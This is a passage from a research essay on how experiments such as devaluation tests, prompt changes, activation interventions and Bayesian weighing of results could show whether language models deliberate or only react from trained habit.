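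The usual division between model-free and model-based planning may also be too simple. *From Memories to Maps* (Fang, 2025) trained a transformer on planning tasks inspired by rodent behaviour and found that it used neither in its standard form. The transformer stored intermediate computations in its memory as it went along and retrieved them when it had to decide. Measuring compute only at the moment of decision can therefore miss work the model did earlier.

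Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a devaluation experiment for language-model agents in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, but have not run it. They would train two copies of an agent to earn rewards, one briefly and one at length, then make one reward worthless and test both copies without feedback. If long training creates a habit, only the copy trained at length should keep responding for the worthless reward, even though it still encodes which response earns which outcome. If the agent encodes this only weakly to begin with, both copies should keep responding.

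Unlike rats, language models may have been trained on descriptions of the experiment, so a model could produce the expected result by continuing a familiar kind of text. To test for this, Schulz and Scheuber would give a written account of the experiment's training to a copy of the model that had not undergone it. If that copy behaved the same way as the trained model, the trained model's behavior would not show that the training had changed how it decides.

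*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) comes closer to testing whether reasoning lets a model abandon an outdated response. In a small file system, background events indicated that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether the file was now locked. When an event made an earlier note wrong, two Qwen models responded little to it unless they reasoned again just before acting, in which case their actions followed the event. Neither filler text nor an accurate table of the locks gave the same benefit.

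The content of the reasoning mattered, because the models also followed reasoning written for a different history, even when it contradicted their own. So the text probably wasn't merely performative. But a model can work out whether a file is locked by counting switches, without comparing alternatives.

### Making the usual answer fail

A better test of deliberation would combine these changes with a measure of compute. Suppose a model plans routes for lorries. The north road is the shortest but crosses a bridge, the south road is longer, and the east road is the longest. On ordinary problems, the model nearly always chooses the north road. Researchers then change only two digits in the prompt, the lorry's weight and the bridge's limit, so the length and wording stay almost the same.

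| Lorry's weight | Bridge's limit | Does the north road work? | Tokens written (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tonnes | 9 tonnes | Yes | 400 |
| 3 tonnes | 5 tonnes | Yes | 420 |
| 7 tonnes | 9 tonnes | Yes | 430 |
| 7 tonnes | 5 tonnes | No | 700 |

Lowering the bridge's limit adds 20 tokens for the light lorry, which can still cross, and 270 for the heavy one, which can't. The difference between these effects is

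(700 − 430) − (420 − 400) = 250 tokens.

Neither digit alone can explain those 250 tokens, because both also appear in problems where the north road works. The closeness of the numbers can't explain them either, since the lorry is two tonnes under the limit in the second and third rows and two tonnes over it in the last. The two-step task uses similar logic, because what a planner should do next depends on both the prize and the destination.

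Researchers would repeat this with many problems and many attempts at each, without telling the model whether it was right. They would record the compute used, the road chosen, and accuracy, meaning how often the model picks the shortest usable road. A model that rejects the north road can still be inaccurate, because it might pick the east road when a shorter one is usable.

| System | Compute when the north road fails | Choice | Accuracy |
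|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberator that considers one road at a time | Rises | Usually south | Stays high |
| Deliberator that considers all roads at once | May stay the same | Usually south | Stays high |
| Reaction that has learned only the usual answer | Stays the same | North | Falls |
| Reaction that has learned a rule for weak bridges | May stay the same | South | Stays high |
| Verbose model | May rise | Whatever it settled on before writing | Depends on that answer |

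A verbose model writes more when a problem appears harder, but the text has no effect on its choice. It can look just like a deliberator if it detects the weak bridge in its first forward pass, selects the south road and then writes a long explanation. Forcing the model to answer before and after it writes can help tell the two apart. If it already chooses the south road before writing anything, it didn't need the text, although it may have compared the roads within the forward pass. If it first answers "north" and changes to "south" after relevant reasoning but not after filler, the reasoning probably contributed to the choice.

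The experiment can't distinguish a deliberator that considers all roads at once from a trained reaction that follows the right rule. A ready-made rule would be less likely if the prompt invented an unfamiliar restriction, such as a law that bars lorries from a bridge if their number plate ends in an even digit. A deliberator that checks badly could still choose the north road.

Harder problems could also raise compute or lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to deliberation, so researchers should include changes that keep the difficulty the same or reduce it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests that alter a grid without making the task harder, and uses probes to read the agent's activations before and after it reasons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), people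 and trained agents played 15 video games and then simpler versions of them. People adapted easily, but the agents' performance dropped. Greater difficulty can't explain the drop, so the agents had probably learned responses that worked only in the original games.

Researchers can also limit compute to see whether the usual mistake becomes more common. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* reports an experiment in which people practised a set of responses for six days and then had to learn new ones. Compared with the shortest preparation times, they gave the old response about 19 percentage points less often when they had 0.5 to 0.8 seconds to prepare, and 28 points less often when they had 1.1 to 1.4 seconds. More time had no such effect in a companion experiment that devalued outcomes. A language model might likewise need extra tokens to override one habit but not another, so researchers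 should test several kinds of change.

### Changing an option's value from inside

Researchers can alter a model's activations while keeping its prompt the same, so neither differences in wording nor anything the model has read about similar experiments can explain the result. Schulz and Scheuber consider this the most informative part of their proposal. They would silence the pathway that links a cue directly to a response. If a habit had been overriding the agent's knowledge that a reward is worthless, the agent should now stop working for it. If that knowledge was weak, silencing the habit shouldn't help. This works only if researchers can separate the two pathways in the network.

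Researchers could find the activations that represent how good the north road is and gradually lower that value on ordinary problems. A system that compares roads should switch to the south road at about the point where the two values are equal. If it accumulates evidence for each road, it should also take longest near that point. If it considers one road at a time, its stopping time should jump when the north road is no longer acceptable, because it then needs a second proposal. A reaction that can produce only the usual answer should keep choosing the north road or break down. In a verbose model, the length of the text might change without affecting the choice.

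When a model's first proposal is almost always good, retries are rare, and researchers could have to observe hundreds of ordinary decisions to see one. Lowering the value of that first proposal could trigger a retry and reveal deliberation.

Researchers have shown that changing a model's internal values or beliefs can change its choices. Demircan and colleagues found an internal feature in Llama that tracked the difference between expected and actual value. Setting it to zero made the model choose significantly worse, while removing the feature least related to this difference did not reduce the similarity between the model's choices and those of Q-learning. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) altered the links that models had stored between items, which gave the models "false memories" and changed their behaviour in predictable ways. Altering the Sokoban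 network's plan also changed its route.

These experiments do not show how such changes would affect stopping time. In Demircan and colleagues' task, for instance, Llama answered each question with a single action word, so it could not take longer.

A change of choice can also be misleading, because the activations that seem to represent the south road's value may only make the word "south" more likely. Researchers could swap the names of the roads and see whether the model still prefers the same route. They could also test whether the altered value affects other judgements about that road, and whether random changes of the same size to the activations have a similar effect.

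### How much should each result count?

The weight of a result depends on how much more likely it is under deliberation than under a reaction. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a model deliberates, and then sees it write more on harder problems. If this happens with probability 0.9 when a model deliberates and 0.7 when it doesn't, the probability of deliberation rises to only

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56%.

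Now suppose the model instead switches to the next-best option when researchers lower the internal value of its usual choice. If this result has a probability of 0.8 under deliberation and 0.1 under a trained reaction, the same calculation gives a 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 89% probability of deliberation. This result is less likely under deliberation than the first, but it is much stronger evidence for it because a reaction would rarely produce it.

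These probabilities are illustrative, and they depend on what kind of deliberator the observer expects. Suppose a deliberating model's first proposals would be so good that it would have only a 0.5 probability of writing more on harder problems. Seeing the model write more on them should then lower the probability of deliberation to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.7), or 42%.

Multiplying results that share a cause can make weak evidence look strong. An observer might record that a model's tokens, response time and cost all rise on harder problems, and assign each rise a probability of 0.9 if the model deliberates and 0.7 if it has only a well-trained reaction. If the observer starts from even odds and treats the three results as independent, the odds of deliberation become (0.9/0.7)³, or about 2.1 to 1, a probability of 68%. But if time and cost rise only because the model writes more tokens, they add no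 evidence, and the probability should stay at the 56% given by the token count alone.

When signals are only partly related, the observer has to ask how likely the second one is once the first has appeared. Suppose an intervention changes both a model's choice and its stopping time, and each change on its own has a probability of 0.8 under deliberation and 0.1 otherwise. Multiplying them as if they were independent would give odds of 64 to 1, or 98%. But a clumsy intervention could disrupt a reaction enough to cause both changes. If the stopping time changes in 90% of the cases where the choice has changed under deliberation, and in 80% of such cases otherwise, the correct odds are

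(0.8 / 0.1) × (0.9 / 0.8) = 9 to 1,

or 90%. The second signal adds only one percentage point to the 89% from the first.

Researchers could estimate these probabilities by running the same tests on networks whose workings they understand. For example, *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that learns which computations to perform by weighing their benefits against the resources they use. Researchers could compare this known deliberator with a network trained to give a single fixed response. However, rates measured on small networks may not apply to large language models.
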